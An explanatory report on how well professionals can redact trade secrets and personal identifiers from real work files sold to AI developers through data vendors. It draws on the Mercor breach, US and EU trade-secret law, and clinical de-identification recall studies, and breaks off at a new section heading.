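# Can human redaction protect secrets in expert work samples used to train frontier models?

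## How work samples reach AI developers, and where a secret can escape

A work sample is a real document, spreadsheet, slide deck, code repository or set of files that a professional produced on the job. By 2026 the companies that build large AI models were paying for work samples, both to train the models on office work and to measure how well they do it. The professional who supplies a sample, called the contributor, usually reaches the AI developer through a data vendor, a company such as Handshake or Mercor that collects work samples or expert labour and sells the result. Many of the files contain something that a former employer or client would want to keep private, so buyers often ask the contributor to redact them first (informally, "scrub" them) by removing, masking or replacing the sensitive content. Lawyers and vendors disagree on whether contributors can do this well enough to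 protect the people and companies in the files.

Suppose that a bank analyst once wrote a credit memo, which sets out the case for and against a loan, about a family-owned distributor of frozen food. The distributor's name, its owner's email address and its account number are direct identifiers, because each identifies someone or something by itself. Its region, its revenue of $41 million and the month in which it lost its largest customer are quasi-identifiers. None of these identifies the distributor on its own, but a competitor who reads all three may well work out which company it is, which is called re-identification. The memo may also contain a trade secret, such as the bank's formula for pricing loans of this kind. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because outsiders do not know it and that its owner guards. The memo also shows know-how, the method and judgment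 of an experienced lender, much of which would remain if the analyst deleted every name and figure.

### Why developers want real files

Developers train language models mostly on public text, which includes little of the material people produce while doing office work. Anyone can download a company's annual report, but the manager's instructions, the spreadsheet behind the report and the drafts stay on the company's own drives. Developers need examples of this unpublished material to train a model to carry out a whole office task.

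*An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes*, Jules Roscoe's October 2026 article in Columbia Journalism Review, describes how the vendor Handshake approached the journalist on LinkedIn. Handshake wanted one story from beginning to end: the pitch, the notes, the interview transcripts, the source documents, the drafts with the editor's markup, the published piece and any correction. It called that progression "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us". Mercor wanted similar detail in finance documents. Its May 2026 listing gave priority to files with charts, detailed methodology, stated assumptions and notes on how to reproduce the analysis, and it excluded anything that AI had written or helped to write (Mercor, 2026). The features that raise a document's price are often the ones that make it sensitive.

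Handshake's AI division, which works with eight AI labs, reached a billion dollars in gross revenue within fifteen months, by Roscoe's account. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of AI models, according to financial documents that Weinberg and Hornstein describe in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Most of that revenue presumably comes from expert labour, such as writing and grading tasks, and neither company has published how much comes from the old files it buys.

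### Training and testing

During training, the developer's software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to narrow the gap. Developers first do this with an enormous amount of general text. In the later stages, called post-training, the model learns from selected examples, ratings or rewards. A work sample would normally be used at this point. The manager's request becomes the prompt, and the analyst's memo becomes an answer to imitate. Alternatively, experts turn the memo into a marking scheme, and the software rewards the model for meeting it.

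Testing does not change the model's weights. The model receives the same request and writes its own memo, which graders compare with the analyst's. If a developer uses a file only for testing, the model retains nothing from it and cannot repeat it later. The file could still leak, because it sits on servers, graders read it, and the developer may publish it as part of a test. The developer could also train on the file later, since a task with a good marking scheme works as well for training as for testing.

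A contributor will find it hard to learn whether a file is for training or evaluation. OpenAI told its contractors that it wanted to "measure how well AI models perform", but Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* described the same project as both. Handshake wrote to Roscoe that it licenses documents to test AI, but Roscoe concluded that Handshake was buying content to feed into a model.

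### What the buyers asked for

Handshake began in 2014 as a job-search platform for college students and added AI work in 2025. It offered Roscoe $1,000 for a "case", meaning at least fifty linked documents of varying length in at least three file types. It also buys documents by the page. Its August posting, *Professional Document Contributor* (2026), offered $6 for each accepted page, for up to fifty documents of up to 100 pages each, or at most $30,000. *Professional Document Contributor (India)* (2026) had the same limits but offered $1.50 a page. Handshake invited consultants, lawyers, financiers, engineers and data scientists to send documents such as memos, briefs and specifications, and told Indian applicants that they could do so alongside their main job. Both postings limit the offer to documents "that you own or are authorized to share".

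These prices leave little room for careful redaction. A $1,000 case pays at most $20 a document, so a contributor who spent half an hour checking each one would work at least 25 hours and earn at most $40 an hour. Contributors paid by the page would earn $72 an hour in the United States and $18 in India if they spent five minutes on each page, and Handshake pays nothing for pages it rejects.

Mercor, which recruits experts in fields from medicine to law, has been inconsistent about whether it wants work done for employers. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was seeking material from people's previous jobs, including production files from visual effects artists. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, Mercor said it "does not buy intellectual property", but messages it had sent included the phrase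 "looking to purchase". A month later its finance listing excluded anything owned by a current or former employer, under a confidentiality restriction or under another person's copyright, yet invited investment memos, audit reports and updates for company boards. People rarely write those for themselves, so a contributor who took the exclusion literally would have little to send.

Another listing, Mercor's *Intellectual Property Lawyer*, offered lawyers $100 to $120 an hour to build a "realistic digital workspace" around the folders they use daily, with client memos, patent drafts, opinion letters and email threads. A lawyer could invent every file, but the quickest way to make the workspace realistic is to start from the real folders.

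In January 2026, WIRED reported from internal documents and presentations that OpenAI, working with Handshake, was asking contractors for tasks they had "actually done" at work (recounted in Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*). For each task, OpenAI wanted the request, such as a manager's instructions, and the deliverable. The deliverable had to be the actual Word document, PDF, spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository, not a summary. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and material nonpublic information such as internal strategy, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool named "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice on how to do so. It also accepted fabricated examples if they were realistic.

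### The path of one memo

Before redacting anything, the analyst with the credit memo has to judge whether the file can be shared at all. The condition that experts "own or are authorized to share" their work is a legal one. Work done for an employer usually belongs to the employer, and many employees have signed confidentiality agreements. The Handshake and Mercor terms don't provide for asking the bank, so the analyst alone decides whether the file meets the condition. To protect its own clients' secrets, however, Mercor's guidance forbids the experts it hires to share screenshots of completed work or to use work produced for its clients anywhere else.

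The analyst then redacts the sample, again working alone. A tool can flag a name or a phone number for removal, but it can't detect that the distributor's loss of its largest customer never reached the press, or that the bank has never shared its pricing formula with outsiders.

The vendor then checks the file, mostly for things other than secrets. Handshake's stated criteria are eligibility and quality. In its finance listing, Mercor promised to evaluate "structural richness and visual polish". A reviewer may well notice a client's name that the analyst missed, and software such as Mercor's automated pipeline can help. But a reviewer who never saw the original cannot tell which of the remaining figures were confidential. The check also happens after the upload, so Mercor holds even the samples it rejects until it deletes them, which it promised to do promptly.

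The memo is then stored on the vendor's systems, or on the developer's, since many of Mercor's customers run the work on their own platforms. From there it goes to the developer's staff and into training, testing or both. If the analyst left a secret in, each later handler has less context for spotting it than the analyst had. The public terms give the bank and the distributor no role in any of these steps.

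### Five ways out

A secret that survives redaction can escape by five routes, and the first three require no fault in any model.

1. People read the file. Vendors' reviewers, graders and the developer's researchers all may. Vendors hire graders for their knowledge of a field, so the person marking the memo may be a lender, and in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article from October 2025, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that some of its contractors still hold their day jobs. A reader of that kind is the one most likely to recognise the distributor.

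2. Someone steals the stored files. An attacker who gets into a vendor's systems may find samples from thousands of contributors in one place, possibly including rejected ones that the vendor has not yet deleted.

3. The developer publishes a test set. Outside researchers cannot repeat a measurement without the tasks, so developers have a good reason to release some of them. Anyone can then download the memo, compare it with news reports and company registers, and keep a copy after the developer withdraws it.

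4. The model repeats the text. Models sometimes retain particular passages from their training data, which researchers call memorization, and a user may get such a passage out by accident or by trying. This can happen only if the developer trained on the file.

5. The model learns the know-how. After training on many memos it may weigh loans somewhat as the bank's analysts do, with no sentence of any memo in its output. Redaction of names and numbers does little against this. Foody has argued that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee, a more generous view than many employers would take.

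### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. Mercor was one of the victims. Lapsus$, an older gang that extorts companies over stolen data, then listed Mercor on its leak site and offered what it said was Mercor's data at auction.

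The Mercor breach is the clearest case so far of a leak in this trade that did not involve a model. It is easy to overstate because the most alarming details come from people trying to sell the data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported claims of up to four terabytes and published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that the gang selling the data claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, relayed a breakdown of the data by type, and SecurityWeek listed what the gang was offering to bidders.

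Mercor (2026) published its own findings in a public update on June 25, describing the effects on experts and customers as very limited. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirmed that the intruder had access between March 24 and March 30 and had downloaded data.

| | What attackers claimed or others reported | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | Hundreds of gigabytes (Smalley); over four terabytes (SecurityWeek) | That data left its systems; no amount |
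| Experts' data | A 211-gigabyte user database, plus three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents (SANS Internet Storm Center) | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| AI developers' data | Customers' datasets and details of secret projects, in unconfirmed reports (Nolan) | "Very limited" impact on customer information |
| Other companies' material | "Employer data" and "proprietary information" in the auction list (SecurityWeek) | Nothing on this point |

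The last row matters most for work samples but has the weakest evidence. Neither the auction list nor Mercor's notices mentioned contributors' uploaded documents. "Employer data" could mean files from experts' former workplaces or records on the companies that hire through Mercor. The gang also claimed 939 gigabytes of source code, most of which may be Mercor's own.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days of the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The developers were concerned partly for their own secrets, since a vendor's files can reveal how a developer trains its models. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement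 that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. The Next Web reported that one class action covers more than 40,000 people, which is under one percent of five million and so consistent with Mercor's "very limited subset".

Lawsuits also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which quoted the Wall Street Journal. Mercor disputes the suits' claims and called them speculative. The same account reports an allegation that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. If that is right, redacting the uploaded file would not be enough, because a screenshot taken while a contributor was working might show the original with the names still in it.

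### Two starting views

Buyers assume that clear instructions and a good tool are enough to protect secrets, and there is a reasonable case for this. The analyst wrote the memo, knows the client and remembers what was public at the time, so no reviewer at a vendor or an AI lab will have as much context. OpenAI's instructions covered trade information as well as names, and a contractor who was unsure could invent an example instead. Most memos also become outdated. A frozen-food distributor's finances from five years ago may interest nobody, and a stranger would still have to find a single missed detail among thousands of files and understand what it means.

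Critics reply that contributors are the wrong people to decide what to redact. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that a lab places "a lot of trust in its contractors" when it leaves them to judge which details are secret, and he doubted that labs take the time to catch the secrets contractors miss. Contributors earn more by redacting quickly and lightly, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone else, although contributors would also face the consequences of breaching a confidentiality agreement. Foody told TechCrunch that Mercor instructs contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but conceded that at its scale "there are things that happen".

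OpenAI's conduct gives the critics some support. Abdullahi reported that OpenAI considered acquiring data from companies that had shut down, but dropped the idea over concerns about fully removing personal information. The comparison is limited, because a defunct company's archive, full of staff emails, is much harder to clean than one memo. Still, OpenAI has far more resources than any contributor, and it was not confident it could remove all the personal information.

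The analyst may not be able to recognise a secret on the page, though both sides tend to argue as if they could. The owner's email address is easy to recognise, but the analyst may not know whether the bank guards the loan-pricing formula, whether rivals already use something similar, or whether it counts as the analyst's own professional skill.

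## Deciding what in a document is secret

A reviewer can check any document against a list of personal identifiers, such as names, addresses and account numbers, usually without knowing anything about the people in it. Nobody can write a similar list for company secrets, because whether a figure or a method is secret depends on facts outside the document: who else knows it, what it is worth to them and what its owner did to guard it. One bank may guard its loan margins while another publishes them in a brochure. Information can also stop being secret if a newspaper reports it.

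### How the law defines a trade secret

The main US definition of a trade secret is in a section of federal law that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 revised. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers all forms of business, financial, scientific and technical information, including formulas, methods, plans and compilations. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. It must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, this second condition referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit from the information. Contributors therefore have to consider what rivals know, as well as what a stranger would find interesting.

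Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that the EU had no common definition of a trade secret until 2016. *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has similar requirements. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the directive, information can also be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The directive excludes trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

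WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, advises that practically any information can qualify if it meets such conditions. The analyst cannot check any of them by reading the page.

### What a list of identifiers misses

Suppose the analyst who wrote the credit memo on the frozen-food distributor, here called Brindle, also wrote a short pricing memo. Everything in the pricing memo is invented. A "point" is one percentage point of interest, and the bank's cost of funds is the rate it pays to borrow.

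> Charge Brindle Frozen Foods 3.00 points over our cost of funds on its $6 million credit line. The standard grid gives 2.75. Add 0.25 for every ten points by which the largest customer exceeds 20 percent of sales. Brindle's largest customer is at 40 percent, so add 0.50. Take off 0.25 because the owner is moving the payroll account to us. Do not lend against the frozen stock. We did so with two distributors in 2022 and recovered 30 cents on the dollar, because buyers refused stock without complete temperature records. Review the rate if two of these get worse in one quarter: local electricity prices, store closures announced by Brindle's customers, and suppliers' court claims against Brindle.

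A reviewer working from a list of identifiers would remove Brindle's name and perhaps the loan amount. The rest of the memo contains several things the bank may want to keep secret.

The watch list in the last paragraph uses only public facts, but a combination of public facts can be a trade secret. Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Reaffirms Protection for Combination Trade Secrets* (2018) traces that rule to a 1965 decision about chemical manufacturing. A more recent example is *AirFacts, Inc. v. de Amezaga* (2018), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a US appeals court. Diego de Amezaga worked for AirFacts, which audits airline ticket prices, and spent about four months drawing flowcharts of ticket-price rules. He took the rules from a company that collects public fare data and sells access to it, and added processing steps and "things from [his] head". After he left AirFacts, he used his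 old login to download two of the charts and sent them to a travel agency with a job application.

The trial judge heard five days of evidence and decided that the flowcharts were not trade secrets, partly because the information in them was public. The appeals court held that they were, according to Midpage's case summary, *AirFacts, Inc. v. Diego de Amezaga*. The courts disagreed partly about law rather than fact, but a contributor has to get the law right too, and in a few minutes. The bank's watch list has a weaker claim to being a trade secret than the flowcharts. If any competent lender could come up with it in an afternoon, a court might find it readily ascertainable, so the analyst also has to guess how easily a rival could recreate it.

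The warning about frozen stock is negative know-how, the legal term for knowledge of what failed. It contains no formula and reads like ordinary caution, but the bank learned it by losing money on two loans, and a rival who reads the memo can avoid the same losses. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret laws, interprets the definition of a trade secret to include research proving that a process does not work. A contributor is likely to miss this kind of secret because people tend to think of failures as embarrassing rather than valuable.

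The order of the first paragraph reveals the bank's pricing method. Even if the analyst blanked every number, a reader could still see that the bank starts from a grid, charges more when the borrower depends on one customer, and gives a discount for payroll deposits. A spreadsheet also reveals its method when somebody clears the values but leaves the formulas or column headings. Software that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to flag.

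### What each cut removes

The table shows what happens if the analyst removes the names, then the figures, then the pricing logic.

| What the analyst has removed | What a rival bank still learns | What a model could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The whole formula, the recovery rate on frozen stock and the watch list; a lender in the region might also guess who Brindle is | Nearly everything, because the arithmetic still works |
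| Names and figures | What the bank charges extra for, what earns a discount, why lending against frozen stock failed, and the watch list | The order of the reasoning, but not how large each adjustment should be |
| Names, figures and the pricing logic | Why lending against frozen stock failed, and the watch list | How to word a warning and schedule a review, but nothing about setting a price |

The last column is a guess, because developers do not publish how much training value each cut removes. The last row shows a problem for anyone who writes redaction instructions. An analyst told to remove the pricing logic would probably delete the first paragraph and keep the other two, which contain no pricing formula. But a rival might want those two most, and deleting them as well would leave only the memo's title.

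Buyers pay for the know-how, so careful redaction of company secrets tends to destroy what they are buying. Redacting personal identifiers mostly does not, since a model learns as much about loan pricing from "Company A" as from "Brindle". Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese-language article about Handshake, gives the example of a petroleum engineer, whose way of combining well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next rarely reaches the public internet in full. Programmers have left a far more complete record of their work in public code repositories, which the article gives as one reason AI agents improved faster at software than at other jobs. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, as saying that his company helps models with "the messiness of the real world", much of which heavy redaction removes.

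The trade-off is milder for common methods than for unusual ones. A developer that wants a model to price loans mostly needs the methods competent lenders share, such as charging more when a borrower depends on one customer. The bank cares more about keeping its own thresholds and failures secret, and these may add little to a model that has seen memos from a hundred other banks. An ideal redactor would delete what is peculiar to the bank and keep the common method, but an analyst who has worked at only one bank has little way of telling which is which.

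Replacing real values with realistic false ones, called surrogates, helps only partly. The analyst could change every 0.25 to 0.40 and recalculate the total so that the memo's arithmetic is still correct. The rival bank would still see the method, and the model would learn a price that the analyst's bank never charged.

### What the contributor knows

When an analyst at a bank writes a memo, the bank probably owns it. A freelance consultant may own the copyright in a report but still have to keep its contents confidential for the client. The phrase "documents that you own" in Handshake's postings is therefore a poor test of whether a file is safe to sell.

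Former employees also know less about their employer's rules than buyers seem to assume. Whether the bank took reasonable measures depends on access lists, labels, passwords and signed agreements, and a person who left three years ago may remember few of them. The analyst can no longer check the policy on the bank's intranet, and asking the bank would reveal the sale. A missing label is weak evidence that a file isn't secret, since the bank may have protected it by restricting access to the folder.

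Researchers seem to have rarely measured how well employees recognise their employers' secrets. Tests of human reviewers mostly count missed names and other identifiers, which are easier to define than secrets. RedacBench, a benchmark for automated redaction, tests software against written security policies, but a contributor working from memory often has no policy to consult. In the AirFacts case, de Amezaga used charts he had written for his employer as a sample of his work. It is only one dispute, but it suggests that a document's author is not a reliable judge of what in it is secret.

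Some of the vendors' paperwork may add to the confusion. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a 2026 job listing for research and evaluation work, states that contractors' work will not involve access to confidential or proprietary information. That is probably accurate for that project, but if the statement is a standard term, it could also reassure people on other projects who have not thought about what is in their own files.

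Paying analysts per page or per document also discourages caution. An analyst who deletes too much may have the page rejected and lose the fee at once, while the harm from deleting too little comes later, if at all, and falls mainly on the bank.

The bank itself is unlikely to notice, because it would have to come across the memo in a stolen archive, a published test or a model's output, and then recognise it. Removing the names makes the memo much harder to recognise, but if the method is intact, the memo is nearly as useful to a rival as the original. The absence of complaints about work samples is therefore weak evidence that few of them contain secrets.

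### When a tool reads the original

A contributor who is unsure what is secret may get help from an AI tool, such as the ChatGPT tool that OpenAI recommended to its contractors. If the contributor gives the tool the original file, the tool's provider receives everything the contributor meant to remove.

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving an AI agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files in it. Airbnb had given Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, confidential documents under a protective order, a court order that limits what each side may do with the other's files. Before submitting such files to an AI tool, a party had to certify in writing that it could delete them from the tool, that unauthorised people could not access them and that the environment was secure. Without certifying this,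 Tillman kept the files in a folder on his own drive and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use the folder. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that he told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for briefing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

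The ruling interprets the wording of one order and does not decide whether an employee who opens a bank memo in an AI tool has disclosed a trade secret or broken an employment contract. Still, an employer could make the same argument about an agreement that forbids "submitting" or "sharing" files. Contributors also share a practical problem with Tillman, who said he could delete his own copies but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems.

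In March 2026, a Colorado court order in the employment case *Morgan v. V2X* barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless a contract prevented the provider from training on it. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that people share sensitive information with chatbots "often without appreciating what happens to that information once shared". That description fits a contributor who puts an old bank memo into a chatbot through a consumer account.

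### Whether redaction cures a breach

Confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade secrets, and may extend to client lists, internal reports and anything else the employer treats as private. Graves (2025), in *The Part for the Whole in Trade Secret Law*, notes that US states disagree about whether such contracts can protect more than trade secret law does. The EU directive does not change contract law. An analyst who correctly decides that the pricing memo contains no trade secret may therefore still breach a confidentiality agreement by selling it.

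Keeping a document can also breach a contract, and later redaction doesn't undo that. De Amezaga's contract required him to return all notes, reports and other records relating to confidential information, including every copy, when he left. After the appeals court sent the case back, the trial court found that he had broken the contract by keeping a sales diagram and a commission table, as well as by sending out the flowcharts. A former analyst who still has the bank's memo on a home computer may likewise be in breach before redacting it.

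In *AirFacts, Inc. v. de Amezaga*, the trial court awarded only nominal damages for breach of contract and refused to order a royalty for the flowcharts because de Amezaga had not used them commercially. In 2022, the Fourth Circuit affirmed parts of the ruling and sent others back, but the finding of breach stood, according to the National Law Review. A contributor who sold such a file to a vendor would find it harder to argue that there was no commercial use.

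Redaction has a better chance against a trade secret claim. Graves argues that US statutes forbid taking a "trade secret" and do not address taking a fragment that is not secret by itself. On that reading, the bank would have no trade secret claim against an analyst who removes enough of the memo. Two recent rulings make this less certain. In *Caudill Seed* (2022), a federal appeals court said that a defendant need not acquire "each atom of a combination trade secret" to be liable, and a Colorado court took a similar view in 2023. Graves thinks both courts were careless with the statutory text, and adds that neither held anyone liable for using a part that was not secret. His reading seems more natural, but a contributor who relied on it would risk a court disagreeing.

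Light editing gives less protection. Courts have long held that someone who uses a whole secret cannot avoid liability by modifying it, so changing 0.25 to 0.40 might not help. Graves calls this the "modification rule". The EU directive covers unauthorised copying of files from which a secret "can be deduced" as well as files that contain it. If the analyst blanked the final rate of 3.00 but left the grid rate and the two adjustments, anyone could add them up to recover it.

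Vendors and developers may also be liable if they knew or had reason to know that a secret reached them through a breach of duty. The US statute counts inducing such a breach as an improper means of getting a secret. Buyers can point to their rule that contributors must own the files or have permission to share them. A bank could answer that a company offering money for audit reports and board updates should suspect that contributors lack that permission.

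In xAI's suit against OpenAI over material that a recruit had presented, the court recently took a narrow view of a recipient's liability, treating passive receipt as at most acquisition of a secret, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. That gives data buyers limited help, because a vendor that advertises for files and a developer that trains on them are not passive. The position of companies further down the chain is less clear. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that the rules on innocent recipients assume that secrets pass between identifiable people and companies, and it is not obvious how they apply to a secret carried in a model's weights.

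### The worker's own skill

Contributors can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a large part of what the file shows is their own skill. The EU directive gives no ground for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in their work. US law also lets people use public business information that they first learned on the job. Graves gives the example of a saleswoman who had access to her old employer's database of thousands of customers. At her new firm she calls only the customers whose need for the product is obvious and publicly known, and in his view the old employer should have no claim against her. Similarly, the analyst may tell anyone that a borrower who depends on one customer is riskier, since people could hardly change jobs if employers owned that kind of knowledge.

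However, the argument protects a person's use of a skill and doesn't extend to files. De Amezaga made the flowcharts himself, partly out of his own head, and the court still found that they held AirFacts' trade secrets. The analyst could write a new memo about an imaginary distributor, using a lender's judgment but not the bank's steps of 0.25 or the story of its two bad loans. OpenAI would accept an invented memo, but Handshake asked Roscoe for "genuine professional documents", and an invented memo would not be one.

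## How much sensitive text human reviewers miss

Nobody can measure how well a contributor redacted the Brindle pricing memo, because there is no list of the bank's secrets to check it against. Redaction of medical records is easier to measure because US health privacy rules name 18 categories of identifier, such as names, dates and phone numbers, that a hospital can remove to make a record safe to share. Researchers can find the identifiers in a set of notes and calculate recall, the share that a reviewer caught. A reviewer who finds 81 of 100 identifiers has a recall of 0.81. Precision is the share of a reviewer's markings that were identifiers, and it falls when the reviewer removes too much.

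### Doctors reading nurses' notes

The most detailed evidence comes from an MIT experiment reported in *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database* (Douglass, Clifford and colleagues, 2004). Eleven doctors from local hospitals tried to mark every identifier in nurses' notes from an intensive care unit. Nurses typed these notes at least twice a day, with many abbreviations and misspellings. Each doctor received a written definition of an identifier with examples, then read notes on a tablet computer and tapped the words to remove. The doctors earned $50 an hour, plus $200 for the best performer in each group of six.

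In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008), Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues split a collection of medical notes into four sets, and three doctors read each set separately. Another clinician then settled the disagreements, and a simple program searched for identifiers that all three had missed. The final collection had 2,434 notes, about 334,000 words and 1,779 identifiers, including 211 that the team had added by hand, partly to include harder cases.

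Doctors working alone found 81 percent of the identifiers on average, ranging from 63 percent for the weakest to 94 percent for the strongest. Their precision averaged 0.98, so nearly all their mistakes were missed identifiers rather than wrongly marked text.

Neamatullah and colleagues put the doctors' pace at about 18,000 words an hour, which leaves little time to think about any one word. *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free-text Nursing Notes* (Douglass, 2005) reports that the fastest readers tended to miss the most, and that mistakes increased towards the end of a session as people tired. Doctors missed dates more often than anything else and found text in capital letters harder to check. Clinicians who tried the task in-house said they mostly skimmed for names and dates. Some users of the first version of the software overlooked the scrollbar and never saw the end of the longer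 notes. Reading the notes and settling disagreements took 56 hours and cost $3,200, not counting the time Douglass spent recruiting doctors and arranging their pay.

The notes were also dull to search, because they averaged only 0.64 identifiers each before the team added its extra ones, so more than a third had none. Single reviewers did much better on denser text in *Assessing the difficulty and time cost of de-identification in clinical narratives* (2006), where they found 95.9 percent of the identifiers in 262 notes that averaged 7.9 each. They took about 87 seconds a note. They also had simple search-and-replace tools, which may explain some of the difference.

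Measured recall is probably a little too high, because identifiers that everybody missed never entered the answer key. In the MIT study, only the program could catch what all three doctors had missed, and it added about 2 percent to the key. It had no rule for dates with the month written out, and dates were also what the doctors missed most often, so some may have been missed by both the doctors and the program. The scoring was also generous, because a doctor who marked only part of a name received full credit. Douglass wondered whether that was too lenient.

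### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each independently missed 19 percent of identifiers, both would miss the same 3.6 percent (0.19 × 0.19), and together they would find about 96 percent. The MIT pairs found 94 percent on average.

Those averages make the comparison imprecise because the doctors differed so much in skill. Douglass's appendix gives the recall of every doctor and every pair, so a stricter test is to multiply the miss rates of the two people in each pair. For example, two doctors who missed 15.3 and 13.6 percent on their own would have jointly missed about 2 percent if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.7 percent. All twelve pairs and all four groups of three missed more than they would have if their misses were independent.

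| Reviewers | Average share missed if errors were independent | Average share actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | n/a | 19.1% |
| Two | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Three | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The most likely explanation is that some identifiers are hard for everybody to spot. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular identifier. The chance that two equally skilled reviewers both miss it is *q*². Averaged over all identifiers, *q*² equals the square of the average *q* plus the variance of *q*, which the independence calculation leaves out.

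To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose reviewers miss a hard tenth of the identifiers 64 percent of the time and the rest 14 percent of the time, so that one reviewer misses 19 percent overall. Two reviewers would then both miss 5.9 percent, as the MIT pairs did, and about 70 percent of those misses would come from the hard tenth. Shared habits have the same effect, since reviewers who all skim for names will tend to miss the same dates.

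A second reader is still well worth having, because adding one cut the share missed from 19 percent to 6. A third cut it to 2 percent, and the researchers found no advantage when they tried a fourth on part of the notes. The second reader can also build on the first reader's work. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes a project that marked identifiers in 2,100 Australian pathology reports. The most efficient arrangement was two annotators working one after the other, which saved time without a significant loss of quality.

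Contributors can't easily get help from a second reader, who would have to see the original to be useful. An analyst who asks a friend to check the pricing memo has already disclosed it.

### What recall means for a whole document

Recall is the share of sensitive mentions that reviewers catch, but the bank and Brindle need every mention in a file to be caught. If a reviewer catches each mention with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of catching all *n* mentions is *pⁿ*. The table shows this chance for a file with 50 sensitive mentions, a plausible number for a long credit memo full of names, dates and figures.

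| Recall | Comparable result | Mentions left in, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Average MIT doctor | 9.5 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.94 | Average MIT pair | 3 | About 5% |
| 0.95 | Close to the 2006 study's single reviewers | 2.5 | About 8% |
| 0.98 | Average MIT group of three | 1 | About 36% |
| 0.99 | None in these studies | 0.5 | About 60% |
| 0.999 | None in these studies | 0.05 | About 95% |

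At a recall of 0.95, more than nine files in ten would still contain something sensitive after review. Shorter documents are more likely to be fully redacted. In a clinical note with eight identifiers, a reviewer from the 2006 study would catch all of them about 72 percent of the time.

Real errors are not independent, so the share of clean files can be higher or lower than the 8 percent that independence implies. If half of all contributors catch everything and the other half catch 90 percent, average recall is still 0.95, but about half the files are clean. If instead every contributor always catches 45 obvious mentions and catches each of five difficult ones half the time, average recall is again 0.95, but only 3 percent of files are clean. The MIT data contain both patterns, since some doctors were much better than others and some identifiers were much harder to catch than others. A vendor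 could use the first pattern by testing contributors before buying from them, but testing would not make the difficult mentions easier to catch.

Repeated names are also harder to redact, because the analyst must remove every copy. The pricing memo names Brindle four times. If the analyst catches each mention 95 percent of the time, at least one copy survives in about 19 percent of such memos. The search function helps, because a single replacement removes every copy with the same spelling. A file with 50 mentions of only ten distinct names then has closer to ten items to catch than 50, and a reviewer who catches each item 95 percent of the time catches all ten 60 percent of the time. A search for "Brindle" does not find the misspelling, the initials "BFF" or the owner's surname.

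Reviewers have more chances to miss something when a work sample contains many linked files. Handshake's "case" has at least fifty documents. If each contains five sensitive mentions, a contributor who catches 99 percent of them will deliver a case with no misses about 8 percent of the time. A single missed name may also expose the company throughout the case. If the analyst writes "Company A" in 49 documents but leaves "Brindle" in an email that quotes the same revenue figure, a reader can identify the company in the other 49.

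None of these calculations accounts for how serious each miss is. A year left in a patient's history may not help anyone identify the patient, whereas the owner's email address immediately identifies the company. The MIT doctors found most names, even misspelled ones, so their typical miss was probably less serious than a missed name.

### When careful reviewers disagree

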